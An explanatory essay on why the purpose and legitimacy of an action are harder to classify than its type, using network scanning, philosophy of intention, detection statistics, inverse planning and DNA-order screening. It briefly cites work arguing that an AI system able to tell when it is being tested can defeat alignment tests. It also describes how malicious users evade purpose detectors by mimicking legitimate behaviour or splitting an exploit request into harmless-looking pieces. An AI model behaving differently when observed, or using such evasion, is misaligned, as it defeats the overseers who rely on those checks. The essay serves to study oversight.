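# Why classifying the purpose of an action is harder than classifying its type

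## What is the difference between the type of an action and its purpose?

People who oversee risky activities classify actions by type and by purpose. An action's type is the kind of activity it is, regardless of who does it or why, and its purpose is the goal for which someone does it. A network defender can see that someone is probing a machine, a DNA supplier can see which gene a customer has ordered, and an export officer can see that a crate holds a machine tool. But whether the action is acceptable usually depends on things that are harder to see, such as who is acting and with whose permission. Companies that run AI systems face the same problem when a user asks for attack code.

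A port scan shows the difference. The scanning program sends short messages to each address on a network and records which ports respond (ports are the numbered entry points through which programs receive traffic). Suppose four people run identical scans against the same 256 addresses at one company. The first is the company's own administrator, looking for machines that need updating. The second is a security tester hired to look for weaknesses, whose contract lists these addresses. The third is another hired tester, whose contract covers a different block of the company's addresses and who has scanned past the end of it. The fourth is a thief who wants the customer database.

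All four actions are of the same type, but their purposes differ. The thief wants data, and the other three people want to find security holes before a thief does. Authorization is permission for an action, within stated limits, from someone entitled to give it. The administrator has it through the job and one tester has it through a contract, but the tester who went outside the contract has no more permission for these addresses than the thief has. The target is the system, person or thing that an action affects. Here all four actions target the same machines, which are covered by one tester's contract but not the other's. Legitimacy is whether an action is acceptable, given its purpose, authorization and target.

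Before a security test starts, testers write down the detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties have agreed on, which the US standards agency NIST (2008) calls rules of engagement. *Legal Issues*, a chapter in the manual for the popular scanning program Nmap, advises getting written authorization from the target network before scanning, but the scan itself includes neither the authorization nor the rules.

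In practice, a good motive and the right to act don't always occur together. In December 1999 Scott Moulton, a contractor who maintained the emergency-call system of Cherokee County, Georgia, worried that a new link to a police department would weaken it, and scanned the networks involved. The scan included a county web server that a rival firm owned and maintained. Moulton told the firm that he was testing security, and the firm went to the police. According to Nmap's account, he lost the contract and spent years fighting charges that led to no conviction. His motive was good and the scan was the kind of work he did for a living, but the server belonged to someone else. In the reverse case, an administrator with every right to scan the company's machines could do so in order to sell a list of the vulnerable ones.

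Authorization does not settle legitimacy by itself either, and people in the field disagree about how much it should count. The non-profit Shadowserver scans the entire IPv4 internet (every address in the older, still common numbering scheme) once a day, and it could not get permission from every owner first. Shadowserver's *Is scanning legal?* defends the practice by its aim and by its handling of the results, which go only to vetted network owners who have subscribed. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center's *A Bunch Of Bull in a China Shop* rejects good intentions as a defense, saying that professionals get written permission in advance and that anyone who doesn't is an attacker doing reconnaissance. The internet provider Comcast's terms of use also once banned unauthorized scanning "for any reason". Such a rule means the overseer doesn't have to ask about purpose, but it also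 forbids some scans that do good.

Scanning is dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. The same is true of most security tools, so knowing which tool someone used is little help in identifying their purpose.

### One action, several descriptions

Philosophers worked on this problem well before there were networks to scan. In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe imagined a man pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house's drinking water. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison that nobody notices until it is too late, and has told the man so. The people in the house are party chiefs who control a great state and are exterminating the Jews, and the poisoner has calculated that better men will take over once they are dead. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, his muscles contract, and the pump clicks rhythmically. His arm also casts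 a shadow on a rockery, and from one spot the shadow looks like a face.

The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention*, which reprints the passage with a commentary, points out that the question "What is he doing?" has many true answers. With a single action, he is contracting muscles, pumping water, tapping out a rhythm, and poisoning a household.

Only some descriptions of the man's action are of something he does intentionally. Anscombe's test is to ask "Why are you doing that?" in the sense that calls for a reason. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example that he moves his arm because he is pumping, and he pumps because he is replenishing the house's water supply. If he means to kill the people inside, a further answer is that he is poisoning them. Each answer gives the intention behind the previous description and is also a wider description of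 the same movements. But if he is asked why he is tapping out a particular rhythm, he may reply that he had no idea he was. The question then doesn't apply, and the action is not intentional under that description.

Type labels stop early in such a chain of descriptions. "Scanning a network" describes what both the administrator and the thief are doing. Their descriptions differ further along the chain, where the administrator is "finding machines to update" and the thief is "finding a way in". Where a label stops is partly a matter of choice. For example, "writing an exploit" (code that takes advantage of a flaw) already describes what the code can do, so it includes a little of the purpose.

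Anscombe also gives the example of a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's plank. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action. Similarly, when a tester misreads the contract and scans a system that it doesn't cover, the command that carries out the intended scan is also an unintentional trespass.

Suppose the pumper knows about the poison but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. On Anscombe's account, this kind of answer does not make the poisoning intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reaches the opposite conclusion about a nearly identical case: a man who is paid to pump, and who keeps pumping after he learns of the poison, poisons the household intentionally even though he neither intends nor wants the harm. Whichever view is right, what the man knew matters to an overseer as well as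 his purpose. His purpose is to earn a wage, which is innocent, but nobody would accept the pumping on that ground alone.

Anscombe thought that questions about a man's intentions should start with what he actually does, which she wrote we are tempted to consider last. She denied that calling an action intentional mentions any extra feature present at the time, and she argued against an interior act of intention that decides what someone is really doing. She therefore rejected the picture on which purpose is hard to classify because it is an unobservable event inside the head. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) explains that when we describe what a person in front of us is doing, we mostly list intentional actions, and these are often obvious without any special checking. *Anscombe on Intentions and Commands* (Hubbs, 2016) reads the pump case in a similar way, arguing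 that an observer who can see that the pipe has no holes can know by watching what the pumper knows by acting, that he is replenishing the supply.

Speaks objects to this view because how we learn about a thing need not tell us what it is. We learn about electrons from blips on an instrument, but electrons are not blips. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the orthodox view today explains intentional action through intention as a mental state. But the overseer has the same difficulty on either view. A passer-by who watches the pump and has no idea that anyone is in danger mainly doesn't know that somebody poisoned the source and that somebody told the pumper. Both events could have been observed, but they happened somewhere else. Likewise, the tester's contract is in a filing cabinet, and the theft, if there is going to be one, hasn't happened yet.

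### Counting the mistakes

A classifier is a person, rule or program that sorts cases into categories. One that looks for unacceptable scans makes a false positive when it flags an acceptable scan, and a miss when it lets an unacceptable one through. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable cases it flags, and the miss rate is the share of unacceptable cases it lets through.

Neither rate answers the question that matters most to whoever has to read the alarms, namely how many of the flagged cases really are unacceptable. That share is the precision. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are unacceptable before anyone has looked at a particular one. Say that 100 scans in 100,000 are unacceptable, and that a classifier has a false positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%. It catches 90 of the 100. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 acceptable scans, so only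 90 of its 1,089 alarms are right, a precision of about 8%. With base rate *b*, false positive rate *f* and miss rate *m*,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}$$

The four identical scans are a worse case than this. A classifier that sees only the commands gets the same input every time, so it must flag acceptable and unacceptable scans at the same rate, *q*. Then *f* = *q* and *m* = 1 − *q*, so the two error rates add up to 1, and any cut in misses raises false positives by the same amount. In the formula, *q* cancels and the precision is *b*. An alarm from such a classifier therefore gives no information about whether a scan is legitimate, no matter how well the classifier recognises scans.

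In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from the security team of a US supercomputing centre. They classed 49% of the alerts from 2020 to 2022 as benign triggers, meaning that the alert matched a real event with a legitimate explanation. At least 27% came from attacks that failed, and 24% remained unexplained. So the rules were right about the type of event at least three times in four. As alarms about hostile purpose, the same alerts were right between 27% and 51% of the time, depending on how many of the unexplained ones came from attacks. Only about one alert in ten thousand was related to a successful attack. These figures come from a single centre with an unusually open network, and the benign alerts are a mixed group that includes some 2.5 million notices about things like logging failures.

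The authorized scans in that data are the closest match to the four-way example. The centre's own scheduled scans behaved much like malicious ones and set off about 195,000 alerts. Outside testers and auditors engaged by the centre set off another 2.7 million. Yang and colleagues identified both groups by address, using lists of known scanners and vendors, but the lists were incomplete. Another 384 internal addresses triggered scanning alerts, and some of them turned out to be legitimate scanners that other departments had set up without properly telling the security team. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had installed to test the blocking system and had never documented.

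A trusted address can also mislead in the other direction. In November 2021 an intruder took over one of the centre's servers through a misconfigured database and used it to scan 35 internal machines. Anyone who checked only the address would have thought a colleague was running the scan.

An alarm can be right about the type of an action and wrong about its legitimacy. Microsoft's *Advanced Threat Analytics suspicious activity guide* calls such an alarm a "benign true positive", gives a penetration test (a hired break-in attempt) as the example, and keeps "false positive" for activity that never happened. But a benign true positive is still a false positive when alarms are judged on legitimacy, so an error rate means little unless it is clear which of the two judgments it measures. Such an alarm can also be useful. For a related product, Microsoft advises that a team would mostly want to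 know when someone raises their own access rights, even though the reason is sometimes a routine change.

### A claim that could turn out false

All this suggests that an overseer can usually judge the type of an action from the act and its content, while its legitimacy usually depends on how the act relates to people, permissions and later events. A test would be to give one overseer a record of the act alone, and another the same record plus the contracts, the staff list and the following week's logs. The two should agree about type, but the second should judge legitimacy much better. If both judge legitimacy equally well, the claim is false for that kind of activity.

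*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) comes close to that test. Twelve analysts at a European security centre judged six real cases from their own network. One was a scheduled scan by an internal machine that had set off 15 alerts. The researchers rated this case trivial with context and worth investigating without it. All twelve analysts correctly called it a false alarm, and eight gave the right reason, using the scanner's identifier and a database that lists what each machine is for. Since every analyst had access to the database, the rating without context is only the researchers' estimate. The result does show that legitimacy can be easy to judge when analysts have the right record.

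In another case, eleven of the twelve correctly dismissed some odd-looking traffic from software developers, but only one could explain why it was harmless. Some told Moosmann and colleagues that it had felt normal. That instinct may be sound on a familiar network, but a patient thief would also try to make their traffic seem normal.

The claim has exceptions. Type can be hard to judge when someone tries to hide it. Nmap offers decoys, forged source addresses and very slow timing, and at the supercomputing centre 4 of the 11 successful attacks set off no network alert. Purpose is sometimes clear from what happens next. According to the Nmap manual, a scan followed closely by an exploit "broadcasts the intention loud and clear". That is usually true, though a hired tester with the right contract may run the same scan and then the same exploit.

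## How far can purpose be inferred from behaviour?

Running an exploit right after a scan is evidence of a hostile purpose because few people with an innocent reason to scan would go on to run an exploit. People reason like this every day, and often reliably. In an example from *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, a colleague walks three blocks to a fancy café even though the office has a free coffee machine, so the colleague probably cares a lot about coffee.

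### From actions back to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, built a mathematical model of this reasoning. Planning starts with a goal and works out actions. Inverse planning starts with the actions. The observer takes each possible goal in turn, works out what a fairly sensible person with that goal would do, and checks how well this matches what the person did. Bayes' rule then gives

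$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer saw anything. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability of these actions if the person had that goal. The likelihood also depends on the surroundings, since a detour is weak evidence about the goal when the direct road is closed. The model allows for imperfect planning by assuming that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, and a parameter sets how consistently they do so.

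To compare the model with human judgment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told participants that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. A wall stood in the middle of the maze, sometimes with a gap in it. When the alien walked around a wall that had a gap, participants thought it less likely to be heading for a goal that lay straight through the gap. They did not draw this conclusion when the alien took the same path around a solid wall, where it had no shortcut.

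The best version of the model, which let the alien change its goal occasionally, produced ratings that correlated with the participants' at 0.97. In a second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point, and the correlation was 0.95. In a third, 23 people watched aliens take various routes, some with detours, and predicted which way they would go from a new starting point. A version of the model that allowed intermediate goals correlated with these predictions at 0.96, while a version with a single fixed destination showed almost no correlation (−0.03).

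These figures measure how closely the model's judgments match people's, and people can be wrong about a goal. A much cruder rule, that the alien is heading for whatever it last moved toward, scored 0.96 in the first experiment and 0.91 in the second, although an extended version scored only 0.54 in the third. The participants also had a lot of help, because they knew that the alien had a goal, they knew the possible goals in the first two experiments, and the alien had no reason to mislead them.

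An overseer needs to know whether a guess about purpose is correct and how much behaviour a correct guess requires. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, using planning problems such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each system received a list of possible goals, about 14 on average, and some or all of the actions from a plan. One system was a conventional program that looks for landmarks, which are actions that anyone with a given goal must take at some point. It ranked the true goal first, sometimes tied with others, in 45% of problems when given a tenth of the actions and in 99% when given all of them. GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, went from 67% to 97%, although with a tenth of the actions it had about five goals tied for first place on average. OpenAI's older GPT-4o never got above 45%,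 however many actions it received.

Behaviour can identify a goal almost perfectly when different goals call for different actions and the observer sees enough of those actions. But these recognisers had a complete list of candidate goals and an accurate record, and nobody was trying to deceive them. They also reached their best scores only once the plan was finished. An overseer with a complete record of a theft can be just as confident, but can no longer prevent it.

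Inverse planning is more reliable when the person being observed cooperates and wants their goal to be understood. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that works out what its human partner is trying to build, revising its guess as the partner adds or removes pieces or sends a message. An overseer watching a thief can't rely on this cooperation, because the thief wants the overseer to guess wrong.

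### When two purposes predict the same actions

For two competing purposes, Bayes' rule has a convenient form:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one purpose than under the other. Baker and colleagues mention a chef who sends a cook for two raw eggs, which is a sensible step toward either a frittata or a soufflé. If the errand is equally probable under both, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the errand doesn't help an onlooker tell which dish the chef plans to make. Similarly, in the mazes with a solid wall, participants rated two of the goals about equally until the alien got past the wall, because up to that point it was on the shortest path to both.

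Usually two purposes overlap without predicting exactly the same behaviour. Suppose that people who have just written an exploit do one of three things next, and that an overseer can see which:

| Next visible step | Legitimate users | Malicious users |
|---|---|---|
| Test it on their own machine | 70% | 30% |
| Stop there | 20% | 20% |
| Run it against an outside machine | 10% | 50% |

The overseer's best rule is to flag everyone who runs the exploit against an outside machine. Its false positive rate of 10% and miss rate of 50% add up to 60%, and no other rule based on this table has a smaller total. Also flagging people who stop there, for example, would cut misses by 20 points but raise false positives by the same amount.

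The quantity behind this limit is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here it is 50% minus 10%, or 0.4. Call the distribution of records from legitimate users *P* and the one from malicious users *Q*. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same record amounts to a choice of which set of records, *A*, to flag. Its false positive rate *f* is *P*(*A*) and its miss rate *m* is 1 − *Q*(*A*), so

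$$f + m = 1 - \big(Q(A) - P(A)\big) \geq 1 - \text{TV}(P, Q)$$

*When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (2026) states the general identity, which also covers classifiers that partly guess at random. If the two purposes are equally common, the classifier's overall error rate is the average of *f* and *m*, so the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, or 30% in the example. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) gives this formula as the special case for equal priors.

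This bound applies to every classifier whose only input is these records, even one built with exact knowledge of both distributions and unlimited computing power. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), a set of textbook notes, states that any test must sometimes err unless the two distributions have essentially no overlap.

Malicious users can increase the overlap by imitating legitimate ones. If they follow the legitimate pattern three times in four, they run the exploit against an outside machine only 20% of the time. The distance then falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and the lowest possible error rises to 45%. If they follow the legitimate pattern every time, the distance is zero and the overseer can do no better than chance. The four identical scans in the previous section were an example of this.

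A thief can't copy a hired tester all the way to the end, because a thief who reported the holes to the company and took nothing would not have stolen anything. The thief has to depart from the tester's plan at some point, and the overseer can act only if the departure is visible and happens early enough. A wider view helps because it may show that departure. Adding the contract or the following week's logs to the record can never reduce the total variation distance, since a classifier can ignore them, and it will often increase the distance a great deal.

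People who know that someone is watching choose their behaviour with the watcher in mind. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* gives the example of house buyers who feign disinterest to get a better price, and sellers who respond by ignoring it. A buyer who really isn't very interested then can't prove it by looking uninterested. Similarly, *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when an AI system can tell it is being tested, a limited number of tests may fail to identify its aim, even if the same tests would work on a system that behaved the same way whether or not it was being tested.

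### If the observer knew everything a person would do

The limits described so far come from seeing too little of someone's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem of inferring purpose would remain even if the observer knew exactly what a person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is very short, because one possible planner produces that behaviour no matter what the person wants.

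A break-in, for example, could be the work of someone who wants the customer database and is good at getting it, or of someone who wants the database to stay safe but always does the worst thing for that goal.

A preference for simple explanations does little to rule out the second story, even though most people would call it absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Changing "wants the database and plans well" to "wants the opposite and plans backwards" adds almost nothing to that length, since it only puts a minus sign in front of each part. The simplest explanations also include empty ones, such as that the person wants to do exactly what they did. These results hold for programming languages that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that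 the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than the empty ones, and they support this with examples of how intricate human biases are.

Yet people do judge each other's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share "normative assumptions", not learned from observation alone, about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. An overseer has these assumptions too, and should not excuse a burglar because he might be a friend who wants to help the householder but always acts against that aim. The result therefore barely weakens inference about ordinary competent people. Baker and colleagues' model includes the same kind of assumption, that the alien plans fairly well and would rather walk less.

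The assumption of competence causes errors when people act by mistake. The tester who misread the contract and scanned the wrong addresses did what a deliberate trespasser would have done, so an observer who assumes that people do what they mean to do will blame the tester for trespassing on purpose. Habit causes similar errors. As Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) point out in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, much human action comes from past reinforcement rather than from planning. An administrator who scans the same addresses every Monday may go on doing so after the company has sold one of the machines. Beginners' purposes are also hard to infer. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning to act well, and find that the observer can have guarantees in only some cases.

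Even if a person plans perfectly, their behaviour leaves some ambiguity about their purpose. Suppose a courier receives a bonus on entering each town and pays it back on leaving, with an adjustment for the delay. The courier's best route is the same with or without the bonuses, so an observer can't tell from the route whether they exist. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the general result that expert behaviour determines a reward function only up to changes of this kind. Different combinations of beliefs and wants can also produce the same behaviour. A man who crosses the street may prefer the other side, or he may wrongly believe there is a dog on this one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that behaviour does not identify preferences and beliefs together unless the observer adds further restrictions, such as treating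 one of them as known.

Knowing an agent's goal doesn't always make its behaviour predictable. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each one works. The observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise and has seen all the results. New patients then arrive who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen, but they lead to opposite treatments for the new patients. In other cases, the past data is enough to rule out some choices. A good record therefore gives an overseer weaker evidence of how an agent will behave once it has new powers or works in a new setting.

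### Rarity and weak evidence

If 5,000 of 100,000 sessions on a computer service involve exploit development, a type detector that is right 99% of the time on both classes will find 4,950 of them. It will also wrongly flag 950 of the other 95,000 sessions, so its precision will be about 84%.

Suppose 20 of the 5,000 exploit sessions are malicious, and a second detector screens all 5,000 for signs of malicious purpose. It catches 80% of the malicious sessions and has a false positive rate of 5%, so it flags 16 malicious sessions and 249 legitimate ones, for a precision of about 6%. It misses the other four malicious sessions, which nobody would discover without checking some of the unflagged sessions.

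Most of the detector's flags are false alarms because few exploit sessions are malicious. Before a flag, the odds that an exploit session is malicious are 20 to 4,980, or 1 to 249. The detector flags 80% of malicious sessions and 5% of legitimate ones, so a flag makes the odds 16 times higher, or 16 to 249. This factor, the likelihood ratio, would have to be 249 to reach even odds. If the detector still caught 80% of malicious sessions, its false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.3%.

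The type detector has two advantages here. It looks for something more common, and its evidence is stronger. Exchanging one advantage at a time shows how much each one matters:

| Precision when the detector... | ...looks for 1 case in 20 | ...looks for 1 case in 250 |
|---|---|---|
| is right 99% of the time on both classes | 84% | 28% |
| catches 80% with a 5% false positive rate | 46% | 6% |

In this invented example, rarity lowers the odds that a flagged session is a true positive by a factor of about 13, and weaker evidence lowers them by a factor of about 6. Rarity would also lower the precision of a detector for a type of action. If only 20 of the 100,000 sessions involved writing code for dam controllers, a detector that was right 99% of the time would find nearly all of them but also raise about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision would be about 2%, lower than the purpose detector's.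 Low precision alone therefore doesn't show that purpose is harder to classify than type.

Reviewing a session is more likely to correct a false alarm about type than one about purpose. An overseer who opens one of the 1,000 false alarms about dam controllers can read the code and see that it is for something else, because the session contained the evidence and the detector misjudged it. But in one of the 249 false alarms about purpose, the overseer may find an ordinary exploit and a plausible explanation, and still be unable to tell the purpose after a second reading.

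Evidence from outside the session can help a lot. Two independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 16, have a combined ratio of 256, which is just enough to make malice more likely than not. The second sign might be the target's owner denying that any test was under way. Combining two detectors that read the same session helps much less, because one good cover story can fool both.

The example also shows why overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a purpose detector. This one makes 253 mistakes in 5,000 sessions, an error rate of about 5%. A detector that never flagged anything would make only 20 mistakes, an error rate of 0.4%, but would be useless. Which errors to accept and where to set the threshold for blocking a session both depend on how much harm each kind of error does.

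### Purpose as part of a plan

All of this assumes that everyone knows what it means for an action to be for a purpose. Privacy law needs a definition. The US health-privacy rule, for example, lets a hospital use a patient's records without their authorization only for listed purposes such as treatment and billing. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) proposes that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan for achieving that purpose.

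For example, suppose a hospital physician also owns a private practice that runs a special test on X-rays. He sends a patient's record there and says he needed a diagnosis. The hospital's auditor wonders whether he wanted the fee.

Under the planning definition, the referral can be for treatment even if the test fails, because the physician was still trying to reach a diagnosis. The referral doesn't have to be necessary either, since an MRI scan might have worked just as well. But it is not for treatment if it is redundant, meaning that removing it from the sequence would leave the diagnosis as good as before. This would be the case if the X-ray had already shown what was wrong and a second opinion would add nothing.

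Tschantz and colleagues make this precise with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what happens next. Each action is scored on how well it serves a given purpose, and later scores count for a little less. A plan is for that purpose if it earns the highest expected total without useless steps. In the example, the physician takes an X-ray and can read it himself 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, he has to send it to his practice, where the test leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time. A diagnosis scores 12 points for treatment. The best plan for treatment is to diagnose at once when the X-ray is readable and send it away when it isn't, because sending a readable X-ray only delays the 12 points.

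The auditor then works out everything that someone planning only for treatment might do, and checks whether the physician's logged actions are included. If the log shows that he sent the X-ray even though it was readable, the auditor has found a violation, because nobody planning only for treatment would have done that.

If the log shows instead that the X-ray was unreadable and the physician sent it, the audit is inconclusive, because he would have sent it whether he cared only about the patient or only about the fee. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability". Under a rule that permits only one purpose, their procedure can prove a violation but can't prove compliance. If the rule forbids one purpose, such as profit, the auditor can clear the physician when nobody planning for profit would have done what the log shows. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive.

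Looking at more patients can help distinguish treatment from profit as the purpose of a referral. Tschantz and colleagues write that the same strategy would be optimal for both, but this doesn't follow from their own numbers. A referral scores 9 for profit whether or not the X-ray was readable, so a physician who wanted only the fee would refer everyone, while one who wanted only to treat would refer one patient in ten. Even if the log didn't record which X-rays were readable, a single referral would have a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of profit, and three in a row, for unrelated patients, would have a ratio of 1,000. A profit-seeking physician could avoid producing such strong evidence by referring only slightly more patients than treatment requires, which is the copying strategy again, but he would give up most of the extra fees.

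Tschantz and colleagues are not very worried by inconclusive audits, because the physician is at worst "doing the right things even if for the wrong reasons". That is fair in the hospital, where the patient gets the same care either way, but it is less reassuring for an exploit, because the harm may come after the log ends.

To check their definition, the researchers asked people online about a hospital case worker who shares a patient's record with a specialist under a rule that allows this only for treatment. The four versions of the story differed in whether the case worker planned to treat the patient or to cut costs, and in whether the treatment worked. The results cover 187 participants, after excluding people who misread the stories. When the case worker planned for treatment and it failed, 95% thought he or she had obeyed the rule. When the plan was to cut costs and the treatment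 happened to work, 71% thought the case worker had broken the rule and 24% thought the opposite. So most participants judged purpose by the plan, not the result. But the stories stated the plan outright, which may have led people to think in terms of plans, whereas a real auditor would have to infer the plan from behaviour.

The procedure also needs a model of everything the person could have done, and it assumes that they plan perfectly. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that this holds people to an unrealistic standard. A physician who sends a readable X-ray because he is tired or unsure of himself would appear to have broken the rule. In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013), they extended the approach to information use, with a planning model that can represent what the person knows.

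They also see a use for their method in writing rules before anyone acts. Regional organizations in the US store medical records that many physicians can open, and it is hard to say when opening one is for treatment. The model compares reading a patient's record with studying general medical literature, which would help with every patient. If the chance of seeing a particular patient is 1 in 10,000, reading the record is the better choice only if it improves that patient's care about 9,700 times as much as studying would. An organization could reasonably turn this into a rule that physicians open a record only when the patient is much more likely than average to come in. An auditor can check that against the appointment book without knowing what any physician was thinking.

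### When purpose is easier to see than type

Users sometimes state their purpose. A user might ask for an exploit and add that it is for wiping a former employer's payroll system. Suppose that one malicious user in 20 writes something like this, and that one legitimate user in 100,000 does, perhaps as a joke or for a novel. The likelihood ratio is 5,000, which raises the odds that the session is malicious from 1:249 to about 20:1. However, such statements would identify only one of the 20 malicious sessions in the example.

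A ransom note makes the purpose of an attack plain. The company that receives it knows that the attacker wants money, but its security team may need weeks to find out how the attacker got in and what they did once inside.

People can also disguise the type of an action. Someone who has already threatened a company might ask for an exploit in a dozen small pieces, each looking like an ordinary programming question. An overseer who has read the threat has a good idea of the purpose, but has to put the pieces together to recognise them as exploit development.

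## How do DNA suppliers decide whether an order is legitimate?

A company that makes DNA to order sees very little of what its customers do. A researcher uploads a sequence, pays, and receives the molecule by post. The US-based Engineering Biology Research Consortium reports in *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) that short pieces can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world and gene-length ones in about a week. The customer then uses the DNA in a laboratory that the supplier will probably never see. The supplier has almost no behaviour from which to infer a purpose, so it has to rely on the sequence and on documents from the customer.

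In October 2023 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published voluntary advice on how to decide whether a DNA order is legitimate. Its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) sets out the procedure, and its *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023) applies the procedure to invented cases.

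### One order, step by step

In the first case, a professor at a well-known US university orders several DNA fragments that encode parts of the Ebola virus's envelope protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. The supplier screens the order for sequences of concern, which are genetic sequences that help make a pathogen or toxin harmful. Nobody has a complete list of these, so HHS starts from two official lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins, one for work inside the US and one for exports, and recommends adding other harmful sequences as soon as practical.

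The software takes each stretch of 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) and looks for the closest match among known sequences. It also translates the stretch into the protein fragments it could encode, because many different DNA sequences encode the same protein. The supplier treats the stretch as a sequence of concern if the closest match comes from a listed pathogen and the sequence doesn't also occur in an unlisted organism. HHS recommended shortening the stretch to 50 nucleotides by October 2026.

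So far the supplier has only classified the order by type. That classification doesn't depend on who the customer is, and anyone with a set of labelled sequences can test how often a supplier gets it right. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes a test that NIST has run every month since August 2025. Suppliers mark 1,000 sequences "flag" or "no flag", and their score depends on 200 that should be flagged and 200 that shouldn't. As of July 2026, the median supplier caught 96.75% of the sequences that should be flagged, and the median accuracy was 97.88%. A supplier with those scores would miss six or seven of the 200 and wrongly flag about two of the harmless ones. The pass mark is far stricter about misses than about false alarms. A supplier that caught everything but also flagged 99 of the 200 harmless sequences would still pass. Sequence screening can also fail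 on unfamiliar designs, because a new sequence may be harmful without resembling any known harmful one.

The supplier also verifies every customer's identity, whatever they order. HHS encourages suppliers to check customers against the US government's consolidated list of people and organizations under trade restrictions.

Because the professor's order contains a sequence of concern, the supplier has to decide whether this customer should have it. The supplier can't decide from the sequence alone, since a vaccine developer and an attacker might order the same fragment. HHS wants to keep such material from anyone without a "legitimate, bona fide, and peaceful purpose". But it recommends authenticating the recipient as "a legitimate member of the scientific community", which mostly means checking who the customer is. The proposed use of the DNA is one of twelve kinds of evidence HHS lists.

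Some of the twelve items can be enough alone, such as proof that the university has reviewed and approved the experiment, or that the laboratory is registered with the federal programme for dangerous pathogens. For a foreign order, a signed statement from the buyer on a standard export form can also be enough, although it is largely the buyer's own word. Weaker items work in combination, such as an affiliation plus the name of the institution's biosafety officer, or past publications plus a research plan. The professor's order stays on hold until the supplier has reviewed enough of this evidence.

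HHS also lists red flags, such as a customer who is evasive about their employer, asks for a misleading label on the package, offers to pay more than the usual price, or wants delivery to a home address. A red flag is a reason to ask more questions, and the customer may have good answers. In another of the invented cases, an amateur biologist with no institution orders hundreds of very short DNA molecules to her home. No single molecule is concerning, but the supplier finds that together they could form two pieces of a gene from plum pox virus, which infects fruit trees. She replies that she didn't know this and had generated the sequences for an experiment on storing data in DNA. She then sends a research plan, several journal articles about her work and a newspaper clipping about her part in a biology competition, and the supplier ships everything.

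A customer orders a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in the buyer's laboratory. The delivery address is a home that also houses a construction firm, and the customer won't explain what research the machine is for. HHS advises suppliers to refuse such an order and contact the FBI.

Suppliers should keep records of orders, matches, follow-up questions and the reasons for each decision for at least three years, even for orders they ship. Investigators can then trace an order if the customer's purpose becomes clear only after delivery.

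### What the documents show

*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) describes how hard it is to turn such advice into standard forms. The forms come from IBBIS, a non-profit in Geneva where two of the three authors work. The paper treats whether the customer is legitimate and whether the use is legitimate as separate questions, since a respectable chemist may have no reason to want a piece of Ebola virus.

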